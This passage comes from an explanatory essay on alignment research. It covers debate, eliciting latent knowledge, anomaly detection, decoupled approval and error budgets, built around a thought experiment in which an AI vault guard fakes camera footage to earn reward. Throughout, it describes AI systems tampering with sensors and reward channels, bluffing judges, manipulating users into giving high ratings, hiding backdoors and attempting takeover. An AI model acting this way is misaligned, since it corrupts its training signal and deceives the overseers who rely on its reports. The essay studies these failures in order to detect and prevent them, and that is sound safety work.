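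The same model acted as solver and critic, so when the judge was weakened, the training that kept its solutions accurate also taught it to bluff as a critic. Kenton and colleagues leave the more general effect of debate training on deception to future work. If developers built a reference set from those debates, it would contain both good solutions and bluffs that had been rewarded.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 was less encouraging. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the easier problems in that study, which its model had largely mastered before training. The result from Kenton and colleagues is the best evidence so far that debate can improve a reward during training, but it comes from problems with definite answers, where developers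 need debate least.

### Does the judge set a ceiling?

The case for optimism is that the judge's helper improves along with the system it criticises. The judge does not have to be superhuman, because better debaters should reduce hard questions to ones an ordinary person can settle. Companies could also use each generation of models to judge the next, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, so the gap between the judge and the system it judges would never have to be as large as the one between a person and a superintelligence.

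Another of their experiments suggests that this may be too hopeful. They used the true answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded it for doing so, but it made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could tell whether a solution was correct but had trouble persuading the judge.

People may have the same difficulty. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aviation. They led about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy gave no improvement.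 But guessing would have given 50 percent, and more than two in five answers were still wrong after the debate. Rewards based on these judgements would be poor, and the mistakes would be systematic where people shared the same misconceptions.

Defenders of debate can reply that better judges are available than one hurried reader. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Developers could also give judges better tools, or let debaters block questions on which people are known to be biased. Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety case to AI research partly because they expect fewer systematic errors there than on moral or emotional questions.

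These improvements raise the ceiling but do not remove it. Training at scale would probably require replacing people with AI judges, which is not a reliable solution either. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the second change could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain from a debate than the human participants did.

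Barnes and Christiano describe a limit that better judges might not overcome. An expert may know something through concepts and instincts learned from thousands of cases, yet have no argument for it that a layperson could follow step by step. A model could have even more such knowledge. In a debate, it would have to turn that knowledge into a very long argument, which might be impossible to distinguish from an obfuscated one.

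The judge also needs evidence that nobody can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. If the photograph in front of the lens is perfect, Bob has no flickering lamp to point to, and neither debater can show the judge the inside of the vault. The model that placed the photograph may still represent what it did, so a judge who could see the model's beliefs would have evidence missing from the footage.

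## Eliciting latent knowledge as a source of correct rewards

A more careful judge will not catch a photograph that leaves no trace in the footage. But if the model's computation represents the photograph, developers who could extract that information could use it in the reward.

In Christiano and colleagues' version of the vault, people score a plan by its predicted footage. With ELK, they would also ask the model whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal and whether the camera will show what is happening in the room. If either answer is no, they give the plan a low score, without needing to understand how the tampering would have worked.

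Christiano and colleagues deliberately ask plain questions and set borderline cases aside. They count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. A model that can predict what people say about diamonds understands the word, and if a robber has swapped the diamond for a fake, "the diamond is in the room" is clearly wrong.

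*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* recommends that developers install more cameras too, but seeks an approach that doesn't depend on them. A sufficiently elaborate plan might get past any set of sensors, and the report objects to continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

### Two reporters that agree on every easy night

The predictor takes the footage so far and a proposed series of actions, infers what is happening, and generates the footage it expects. Developers would add a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions from the same inferences. They would train the reporter on nights when a weak AI runs the vault. That AI may try to tamper with the camera, but too clumsily to fool anyone watching, so people can label these nights with confidence. The developers would then ask the reporter about plans too complicated for people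 to follow, and hope that it still answers honestly.

This hope is plausible at first sight, because the predictor already understands the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. To see how it could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. The predictor's variables might describe what occupies each point in space, while a person's might include a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

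One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond's coordinates in the predictor and answers with whichever of the person's options they fall under. Another, the human simulator, ignores the coordinates and answers with what a person would conclude from seeing only the actions and the footage.

| Night | Is the diamond there? | Label from a person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
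|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI guards honestly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak AI holds up a crooked photograph | No | No | No | No |
| A skilled forgery fools the labeller | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong AI uses a perfect photograph after training | No | None | No | Yes |

On the nights that people can judge, the two reporters give identical answers, so training on those labels does not favour the honest one. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, which reproduces them. If forgeries fool the labellers on 20 nights out of 10,000, training penalises the direct translator for its correct answers on those 20 nights and does not penalise the human simulator.

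A human simulator would leave the reward as inaccurate as before. A photograph that fools a person also fools an accurate simulation of that person, so a plan that uses such a photograph still gets the full reward. The developers would also have the model's false answer that the diamond was safe.

### Labels from someone who knows more

ARC tests ideas like this in a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who has to find only one plausible case where it fails. To counter the human simulator, the builder would naturally look for labels that nobody could produce just by watching the footage.

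For example, a person could run the vault herself, try to fool her colleagues, and then label the nights. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of, and she exploits number 9. Her colleagues think to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, and find nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates her colleagues will disagree with her label. But training could produce a reporter that imitates a much more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would do as well as the honest one in training, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows, such as an obscure way to make transistors corrupt the camera's memory.

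Debate and other scalable oversight methods could teach people more. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work, so that AI assistants honestly explain as much as they can with the available compute. The reporter could then imitate people who are as well informed as that compute allows. But gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less compute than any process that leads a person to understand it. For example, training a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less compute than training a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. The predictor would then contain knowledge that its overseers could not acquire with the compute they had, and even a flawless debate would leave that knowledge out of the reward.

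A more speculative method, imitative generalization, searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The picture that predicts best might have no variable for diamonds. People who adopted it could predict the footage very accurately but have no way to tell whether the diamond was there.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that even with better labels, training would need some way to prefer an honest reporter to a simulator that fits the labels equally well. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one group of proposals for doing this. A reporter that simulates people should contain a lot of information about people. Developers could therefore check how easily another model can predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and avoid reporters that make this easy. But an honest reporter needs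 some of the same information, because it has to know what people mean by "diamond".

These counterexamples show that the methods could fail, but not that they usually would. Simulating a person's whole train of thought is a lot of work, and for many questions translation may be easier to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledged that the counterexamples might never come up in practice. But ARC judged methods by the worst case, and by that standard the problem was unsolved when it announced its prize.

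### The circle between ELK and anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection appealed to ARC partly because it might solve ELK without relying on human judgment. The detector responds to how the predictor arrived at its footage, so it could flag footage that would fool every person.

But the developers need a set of nights without tampering to build the detector, and they wanted ELK to identify those nights. If the photographs are good enough to fool them, they cannot confirm that a reference set is clean until they can find out what the model knows. If anomaly detection is their only way to find that out, they cannot build the detector without clean examples from some other source.

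The easiest reference set to collect consists of nights simple enough to verify, such as those when a weak AI runs the vault and people understand every action. This set is clean but narrow. Developers who are worried only about a scheming model might accept that, because they can treat every unfamiliar night as suspect and have people review it. This doesn't work for ELK, whose purpose is to answer questions about plans that people can't review. A detector built on quiet nights may also flag a successful defence as an anomaly.

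ARC hoped to prevent such false alarms with a two-sensor test like the one Xu described, using a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet night, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe. When the AI stops a robber, both readings are still normal because the diamond is safe, although the AI had to act to protect it. When a robber fakes both readings, their only common cause is his tampering. A detector that looked for the usual common cause could therefore accept the AI's new defence and flag the faked readings. ARC thought this might work for simple kinds of explanation, but it mostly set the idea aside until it understood explanations better.

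Developers could also secure the measurements physically, so that faking them is harder than guarding the diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives several reasons to think this might work. Friendly AI systems could help design the sensors and look for weaknesses. Developers would only need to decide, after a debate over the recordings, whether tampering could have produced them, rather than recognise every attack as it happens. They could also reject anything that looked odd.

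The post also explains why ARC doesn't want to rely on this. If a sensor reading is whatever ends up stored in a datacentre, an AI that seized the datacentre could rewrite every reading, however good the cameras were. Hardening the sensors step by step could also produce a system that works well for years, only because the defenders are physically stronger, and then fails abruptly once it can defeat the sensors. For a reference set, though, the sensors need to hold only while the developers collect the examples, which is a much easier requirement. But those examples would all come from a heavily guarded vault, and the model might behave differently in an ordinary one.

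A third source of clean examples is investigation after the fact. A photograph that fools developers overnight might not fool them when they visit the vault a month later, so they could delay labelling examples until they had looked. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes two ways this could fail. Someone may have tampered with the instruments that record the result, and no available action would repair them. Or someone may have tampered with the means of investigating, so that people who think they are opening the vault see something else. One possible defence is to investigate with the same sensors and equipment that the AI uses, since disabling those would also limit what the AI could do.

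Any of these sources could get a detector started. The detector would still have to extend what it learned from easy, guarded or long-settled cases to the ones developers most want to ask about. Developers could work up to those cases in stages, using the detector to certify slightly harder nights, adding those nights to the reference set, and building a new detector from it. But any photograph that one detector missed would enter the next reference set as an example of normal behaviour.

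### Tampering that is only half done

ARC has another idea that doesn't start from a set of clean nights. According to Matolcsi, it relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI only partly succeeds at faking several sensors, their readings contradict each other. If it tries to guard the diamond and only partly succeeds, the robber may take the diamond, but the readings will still agree that it is gone.

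Developers would treat a plan as tampering if removing any part of it led the predictor to expect contradictory camera readings. Suppose one plan locks the door and sets a trap. When the lock is removed from the plan, the predictor may expect both cameras to show an empty pedestal, so the readings agree. Suppose another plan puts a photograph in front of each camera. When one photograph is removed, the predictor expects one camera to show a diamond and the other to show none. Developers would have to recognise a contradiction, but they wouldn't have to know which past nights were clean.

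Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and might sometimes be useful, but he has several objections. One is that a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, too many to test one by one. This objection worries him least, because he expects an efficient search could find the revealing subsets.

Delegation is harder to deal with. Instead of placing the photographs itself, the AI might pay a crew to do it or build another AI for the purpose. A single payment gets photographs placed in front of both cameras, so no subset of the AI's own actions would cover only one. ARC would therefore delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include separate facts that the crew covers the first camera and that it covers the second, and without one of them the predicted readings should conflict. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. The explanation of an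 honest defence also relies on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he has no idea whether deleting that fact would make the predicted picture incoherent.

The method can also mistake honest guarding for tampering. Suppose the robber wants to steal the diamond and fake both cameras, and the AI protects all three. If the test deletes the action that protects one camera, the robber can fake that camera while the other still shows the truth. The readings then conflict, so the test flags an AI that did what its developers wanted. This weakness is serious because a competent robber will usually try to fake the cameras. ARC acknowledged the problem but had no solution when Matolcsi described it.

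Matolcsi also sees little connection between this idea and ARC's work on explanations, because developers could remove parts of a plan, or add random noise to a model's internal activity, without explaining anything. He supports such experiments, which some researchers call "getting the AI drunk". Developers might use them to detect clumsy tampering long before anyone can delete a step from a formal explanation.

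### Asking what an investigation would find

ARC's estimator is meant to give a chess model a lower chance of winning when the model deliberately plays badly, even though the estimator would never output the statement that the model isn't trying. In a 2026 discussion about his return to ARC, Christiano applied the same reasoning to an attempted takeover.

Developers would use an estimator to predict the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That probability should jump when the model starts trying to take over, even though the estimator has no concept of a takeover.

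In the vault example, this could give developers most of the benefit of nightly inspections without the inspections. The estimator would calculate how likely an inspector was to find an empty pedestal if she opened the vault, and the developers would train the model to lower that probability. The hypothetical inspection would play the same role as the catastrophe detector in low probability estimation. It could be far more thorough than any grader used in training, because nobody would have to carry it out. A model that relied on photographs would no longer get a good score just because the footage looked right.

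This avoids the need for a clean reference set, but it is a much harder task, because the estimator would need an accurate description of the world to work out what would happen in a real room with a real inspector. Christiano expects to get this description by learning hypotheses about the world from data, then separately analysing how a model would behave if they were true. ARC has not reached that stage and is still working on purely computational questions.

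Christiano acknowledges that the question fails if the AI takes over in a way the developers wouldn't notice even if they investigated. He suggests imagining a much more severe investigation, for example by asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and launched a big inquiry at the most damning moment. He thinks being able to answer such questions would be a huge advance and would provide most of what developers want. But he calls even this "far from bulletproof", since the question is still about what people would observe. He says ARC will at some point have to find a way to refer to the causes of observations, by saying something like "the diamond is whatever normally produces these consistent images". He has some thoughts about why that should work, but not a complete account.

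The investigation question is more promising than the fragility test in one respect, because an AI can't defeat it by delegating the tampering. An inspector who opens the vault will find the diamond missing whether the AI or a hired crew put up the photographs. But the question is much further from anything developers could try today.

### Mechanisms that may be impossible to tell apart

Anomaly detection and honest reporting both require telling, from the predictor's internals, whether the camera shows a real diamond or a photograph of one. The Alignment Research Center has asked whether this is always possible, using an old test for prime numbers as an example.

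To apply the Fermat test to a number n, pick a smaller number a, multiply n copies of a together, and divide the result by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes for every choice of a, and most other numbers fail quickly. But 561 also passes for every choice, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of those factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1 = 560. Numbers like this are called Carmichael numbers.

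An AI whose only primality test is the Fermat test might have to find a large prime with some unusual property. If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. The AI would not be lying if it called that number prime, because nothing in its computation distinguishes Carmichael numbers from primes. Similarly, a predictor might predict the footage correctly for both a diamond and a photograph of one, with nothing in its computation distinguishing the two. A planner that searched for good footage would then find photographs, and even an honest reporter could not flag them.

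In this situation even perfect labels would not help, and interpretability would have the same problem. Debate might fail more safely, since developers could refuse to act on predictions that nobody could justify to the judge. Their system would then be weaker than those of less careful competitors.

For prime numbers, the stronger Rabin-Miller test solves this problem by detecting Carmichael numbers with only slightly more work than the Fermat test. But mathematicians used the Fermat test for a long time before they had anything better, and there is no obvious way to derive the stronger test from the weaker one automatically. A model could similarly learn to predict footage without learning to recognise tampering.

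Christiano didn't know of any two clearly different mechanisms that no efficient test could tell apart. Even so, he guessed there was only about a 20 percent chance of finding a formal version of the claim that such a test always exists that was both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The claim would apply to every possible circuit, and he thought it would be surprising for anything so general to be true.

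Later work on planted backdoors gives some support to his doubts. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved that if a class of functions is easy to learn, it is also easy to defend, meaning that someone can detect the inputs that trigger a backdoor. They also used program obfuscation to show that no efficient defence works for polynomial-size circuits in general, a class broad enough to include neural networks of practical size. This rules out an efficient defence that works on every network regardless of how it was produced, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will produce a network that nobody can defend.

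### Experiments in which the answers are known

Researchers can test detectors on cases where they know the truth but give the detector reliable labels only for a clean or easy part of the data. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, built four datasets of this kind. One represents the vault as a list in a short computer program. The list contains a diamond, and a protector and a robber each run some code. Three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in a printout.

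In an honest case, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass and leaves the diamond. In a tampering case, the protector puts in a rock as hard as diamond and rewrites the code behind the other two measurements. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out positive. The team trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector for whether the diamond was really there.

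The detector could learn from 5,000 trusted examples without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In the untrusted set, all three measurements were positive in half of the examples, and a fifth of those were fakes. In another 15 percent, the measurements conflicted because somebody had tampered with only some of them. The technique that worked best on most of the datasets was to train a probe to distinguish these conflicting cases from the trusted examples, then apply it to the examples where every measurement was positive. This technique exploits the fragility of tampering, but the data already contained half-finished attempts, so the team didn't have to delete anything.

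The probe was useful but not reliable. On most datasets it fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers, and on one it did worse than the simplest methods. The team had also written the tampering into the data instead of training a model to tamper. They hoped that in most cases that matter, developers would have several good measurements that could fail only through tampering. But a researcher who later used the benchmark thought nobody could build such measurements for most important tasks people want AI to do.

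Also in 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI introduced "quirky" models, which answer as well as they can when the prompt mentions Alice but apply a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The model can therefore have latent knowledge of the right answer and still give the wrong one, as a human simulator would. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions then has to recognise Bob's reasoning on hard ones.

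In the original version, every normal example contained the name Alice and every quirky one contained Bob, so a detector could do well by relying on the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, instead used 16 names for normal examples and 16 for quirky ones. They trained the detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the names for normal examples, and tested them on the hardest quarter with names not used in training. In one comparison across the datasets, the extra names made detection worse or no better in all but one case.

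They tested many kinds of detector on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous example higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the detectors could also use the test examples without labels, the best one for Mistral averaged 0.936 on that model and 0.791 on Llama. Detection was generally easiest on arithmetic questions. For Llama, the averages on every other subject were below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5.

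No detector worked across all models and tasks. Changing the method usually didn't help much, because a dataset that was hard for one detector tended to be hard for the others. One detector was modelled on a probe that had caught "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in their input. It did substantially worse than the original probe had done on sleeper agents. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods might be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

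These detectors mostly look for unusual statistics in a model's internal activity. They do not explain the model in ARC's sense, so their failures are weak evidence about whether a heuristic explanation would succeed. But they are the tools developers could use now to clean up a training signal.

A rough calculation shows how much the best of them would help. Suppose the scores for normal and anomalous nights follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUROC of 0.936 could then catch about 86 percent of the anomalies while wrongly flagging about 14 percent of the normal nights. If 100 nights out of 10,000 involve a photograph, the developers get about 1,470 alarms, of which 86 are real. If they discard every flagged night, photographs fall from 1 percent of the set to about 0.16 percent. That is a considerable improvement, but still about three times the 0.05 percent limit in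 the earlier example of Christiano's ε test.

The calculation also treats the misses as random. If the developers then trained the vault model on the nights that passed, it would learn from the 14 photographs the detector missed, and those might well have something in common.

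## How the parts would run together

Discarding flagged nights makes a training set somewhat cleaner, but developers could gain more by investigating each flagged night and correcting its reward. The next round of training would then start from better rewards, and the next detector from a better reference set. Nobody has published a complete procedure of this kind. Its parts come from separate proposals, and the links between them are inferred here from what each part requires and produces.

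In the vault example, developers would start with a few thousand nights after which someone tested the stone. They would train the guard on many more nights, and a judge would score each plan after a critic attacked it. Meanwhile, an algorithm would build an explanation of what the guard was learning. The verified nights would show which parts of the explanation count as normal, and a detector would flag any night that depended on other parts. People would investigate the flagged nights with help from AI systems, correct the rewards and the reference set, and train the guard again.

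| Step | Input | Output | Typical error | Where the error goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify a seed set | Nights that people can check | A reference set and an upper limit on its share of tampering | A forgery passes as the real stone, or the set covers only easy nights | Flagging |
| Reward by assisted oversight | The model's plans and a critic's objections | A reward for each night | The judge approves a harmful mechanism | The explanation, because the model learns the mechanism |
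| Build the explanation | The changes that training makes to the weights | An account of the model's mechanisms | It omits a mechanism or merges it with a harmless one | Flagging |
| Flag departures | A new night, the explanation and the reference set | A list of suspect nights | Missed tampering and false alarms | Misses go to retraining, false alarms to investigation |
| Investigate | The suspect nights | A verdict on each | Investigators excuse tampering or condemn an honest defence | Label correction |
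| Correct the labels | The verdicts | New rewards and a new reference set | One night changes, but others with the same mechanism don't | Retraining and the next round of flagging |
| Retrain | The new rewards | A new model | The model learns to avoid flags instead of tampering | The next round of oversight |

In his 2022 post for ARC, Christiano proposed the carefully prepared reference set, the detector, oversight of flagged cases and retraining on them. Johnston and colleagues also suggest using flags to find training signals that developers should investigate or discard. ARC currently plans to build the explanation during training, and the rewards would come from debate or a similar method. The reconstructed part joins debate to ARC's detector, sends the verdicts back to both the rewards and the reference set, and repeats the cycle. Xu's approved list already allowed some of this feedback,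 since people could add a harmless mechanism to it after an investigation, but a loop that corrects its own mistakes also has to remove mechanisms from the list.

Developers can already run debates and inspect samples of episodes, but the middle steps of the loop barely exist. In 2022, ARC divided its share of the work into defining an explanation, finding one, and checking whether a particular behaviour happens because of it. It expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months, and considered finding explanations the main technical risk. Four years later, ARC has mostly set the check aside. In *returning to arc*, Christiano writes that for six months he will focus mainly on ARC's agenda of finding explanations and then using them to detect and address misalignment.

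The seed set will probably cover only easy cases, which is why *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted its detector to easy questions and tested it on hard ones.

### Why the explanation has to grow with the model

A detector that works on a finished model would be much more convenient. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes one for a defender who receives a trained network and knows nothing about its training, but has a set of trusted examples that defines normal behaviour. The method uses influence functions, which estimate how far the model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same parameters. If a new output depends mostly on different parameters from the trusted examples, a different mechanism probably produced it.

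ARC doubts that any method of this kind can be reliable in the worst case, because obfuscation could hide a backdoor in the finished weights. The earlier result about backdoors that no efficient defence can catch comes from *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which describes a game where an attacker gives a function a secret trigger and a defender has to recognise the trigger when someone uses it.

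The defender in this game starts after the attacker has finished. Someone who had watched the attacker insert the trigger might know what to look for. ARC hopes to be in that position with training, which changes the weights in a long series of small steps, all of which the developers can record.

Winer's overview for ARC gives a further reason, which is that the explanation would incorporate each fact as the model learned it. His example is a chemical that makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. If the model has learned about the ozone damage but its overseers haven't, they may approve a plan to manufacture the chemical. An estimator that had also learned about the damage would give the plan a high probability of catastrophe. Arguments from cryptography suggest that nobody could extract all such facts from the finished model, but Winer thinks a monitor could probably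 collect them during training.

He accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that is known to be honest. Developers would probably use the second model to align the ordinary network, then deploy the ordinary one because it would be cheaper to run.

Shared knowledge removes one cause of wrong approvals, but somebody must still decide what counts as a catastrophe. An estimator with knowledge of the ozone layer will flag its loss only if that loss has been defined as one.

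Building the explanation during training also creates practical difficulties. Language models spend most of their training predicting text, before anyone rewards them for guarding anything. The monitor would have to start during that stage by explaining why the model predicts text well, and later adapt that explanation to particular behaviours. Matolcsi found this daunting. He also asked what would happen if a company was only adding more training to a model it had built years earlier. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan unworkable, and the company might have to train a new model from scratch.

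Current tools also don't record the right things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that anomaly detection mainly needs better ways to divide a network into mechanisms. Sparse dictionary learning, a popular technique that breaks a network's activity into recurring patterns, identifies which patterns are active on an input, but not which mechanisms in the parameters are active. However, the review also notes that a detector may not need a detailed description of what each mechanism does.

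### Keeping an action away from its own score

A model can corrupt the loop at an earlier point if its actions affect the scores it receives. Decoupled feedback is meant to prevent this. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can influence every channel through which people tell them what to do. One example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. Changing the user into someone who gives high ratings may be easier for the assistant than being useful.

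The method trains an agent to aim only for immediate approval, which is a person's judgement of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. At each step, the agent chooses two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to the approval it received. If the action carried out tampers with the scoring, it changes the query's score, so tampering doesn't systematically raise the score of the tampering action itself.

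Suppose the guard has two options, which it chooses equally often. It can protect the diamond, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper with the scoring computer, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any score recorded that night. With ordinary feedback, protection scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the guard learns to tamper. With decoupled feedback, the computer adds 10 on half the nights, whichever option the guard asks about. Protection then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the difference is 1, as it would be if the scores were accurate.

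The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the true approval of query k, let c be the corruption, and let g(k) be the change in the weights that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[δ(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

The agent chose its action and its query independently, so the corruption separates from the query. The average of g(k) over the agent's own choices is zero, because the options can't all become more likely at once. The corruption therefore averages to zero, leaving only the true approval.

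Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent could push the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed differed from the true value by more than a set amount.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
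| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Switching to approval and immediate goals produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. In another version of the algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering only from 26 to 12 percent. Each result is an average of just two training runs. The approval came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the experiment tested protection against tampering when the judge was already accurate.

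Uesato and colleagues state that they assume accurate approval, and they suggest debate as one way to provide it. Decoupling could make the judge's task harder, because she has to imagine the consequences of an action that nobody carried out. Decoupling also can't correct her mistakes. She will reject a plan to hold a photograph in front of the camera if she understands it, but if the plan is too complicated to follow and she scores it by its predicted footage, she may approve it whether or not the guard carries it out.

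The proof requires tampering to affect every query equally, an assumption that Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action raises approval of that action in particular. This could matter a great deal for Winer, who wants decoupled feedback for an AI that answers to its user's eventual judgement. Making the user more cheerful might raise the score of every option, but persuading the user to admire what the AI had just done would raise the score of that action in particular.

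*MONA* (2025) uses a related approach to prevent multi-step reward hacking. It trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent has no reason to set up an obscure scheme, because it gets no reward for steps whose value the overseer can't see. It may still exploit the reward in a single step, which *MONA* treats as an easier problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) emphasises a problem the original work left open, which is that the guarantees may weaken as the overseer's approval depends more on what actions actually achieve, until at the extreme the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

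The correction step conflicts with this. If investigators open the vault a month later and change that night's reward, the reward depends on an outcome the guard could influence. Developers could instead use the finding to improve the judge and the reference set, and leave that night out of training. That would weaken the guard's incentive to deceive the investigators, but a guard that did deceive them would still corrupt the judge.

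### An error budget

Errors in the rewards and errors in the detector add up. Suppose a training run has 1,000,000 episodes, of which 1,000 are harmful. In 300 of these, the harm comes from a mechanism that the overseers wrongly approved, so the detector treats it as normal and never flags it. The detector can catch at most the other 700.

| Detector and oversight | Approved harm | Other harm the detector misses | Total missed |
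|---|---|---|---|
| Detector catches 95% | 300 | 35 | 335 |
| Detector catches 99.9% | 300 | About 1 | About 301 |
| Detector catches 95%, and better oversight halves the approved harm | 150 | About 43 | About 193 |

In the last row, the overseers no longer approve 150 of the episodes, so the detector can catch them. Making the detector's miss rate fifty times smaller reduces the number of uncaught episodes by only 34. Halving the mistaken approvals reduces it by about 142, even with the weaker detector. Once a detector is reasonably good, most of the remaining harm comes from errors in the training signal.

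False alarms add to the overseers' work. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,000 harmless episodes, then in the case shown in the table's first row it raises 9,990 false alarms along with 665 correct flags. All 10,655 flags go back to the overseers, though only about 6 percent are correct. At an hour each, investigating them would take one person more than five years. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07 percent.

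The investigators will make mistakes too. Suppose they reach the wrong verdict 5 percent of the time. They would clear about 33 harmful episodes, raising the total missed from 335 to about 368, and label about 500 harmless ones as harmful. Nearly half the episodes they label harmful would actually be harmless. If these errors are random, they mostly slow training down. But some of the 500 may be honest defences that looked strange for the same reason, and training would then teach the guard to avoid that kind of defence.

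Some flags may have a simple cause, such as a broken sensor. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether an unusual data point comes from a faulty measurement or from a change in the process that produced it. In the vault, this would mean distinguishing a broken pressure plate from a thief. The method looks for anomalies within the dataset itself because clean training data is often unavailable. It analyses causal relations between measured variables, not the inside of a neural network, so it could help investigators interpret the sensors but not the guard's computation.

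Developers could avoid most of the investigation by rejecting every flagged plan. Under Christiano's 2022 proposal, the system would choose only plans for which the diamond appears safe and the detector finds no plausible abnormal reason for that appearance. He thought the system could still be superhuman in many cases, because a plan can be too complex for people to understand and still keep the diamond on camera in the normal way. He also suggested asking the AI for plans whose reasons for success are distributed more like those in the reference set, which should reduce false alarms. These measures save labour, but the overseers learn nothing from a rejected plan, and the 300 approved episodes still pass through.

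### When a flag is not enough

The budget depends on developers being able to stop and investigate. Johnston and colleagues distinguish two settings for a detector. In the offline setting, developers collect unusual behaviour as it occurs and use it to improve the detector, so the behaviour becomes less frequent over time. In the online setting, the detector must catch a new kind of behaviour the first time it appears in deployment. Detectors did modestly better offline, where they could learn from unlabelled test examples. The loop is mostly offline and suits low-stakes uses, where no single error does unacceptable harm.

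After deployment, developers would have to shut down a flagged system before retraining it, and Christiano warned that the shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose the guard also runs the air filters around a dangerous virus. Shutting the guard down might release the virus, but the guard might also release it if left running. The developers would need a safe replacement ready before the system was flagged.

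The approach also fails if nobody can judge the flagged case. Suppose the guard responds to a new kind of theft with a plan that neither the investigators nor their AI assistants understand. Approving the plan could reward tampering, and punishing it could discourage the only effective defence. Leaving it out of training avoids both mistakes but teaches the guard nothing, so the next theft may lead to the same plan and the same flag. Christiano concluded that developers would need some other mechanism in such situations. Better scalable oversight might make them rarer, but the detector is most likely to flag unfamiliar cases, which are often the hardest to judge.

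### Whether the errors shrink

Repeating the loop can correct its mistakes or amplify them. In the earlier vault example, honest guarding earned the reward 60 percent of the time and the photograph earned it 95 percent of the time, so photographs rose from 1 to 99 percent of nights in 20 rounds of training. Now suppose that in each round the developers find some fraction of the rewarded photographs and take the reward away.

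| Rewarded photographs found each round | Share of photographs after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 50% | About 0.01% |

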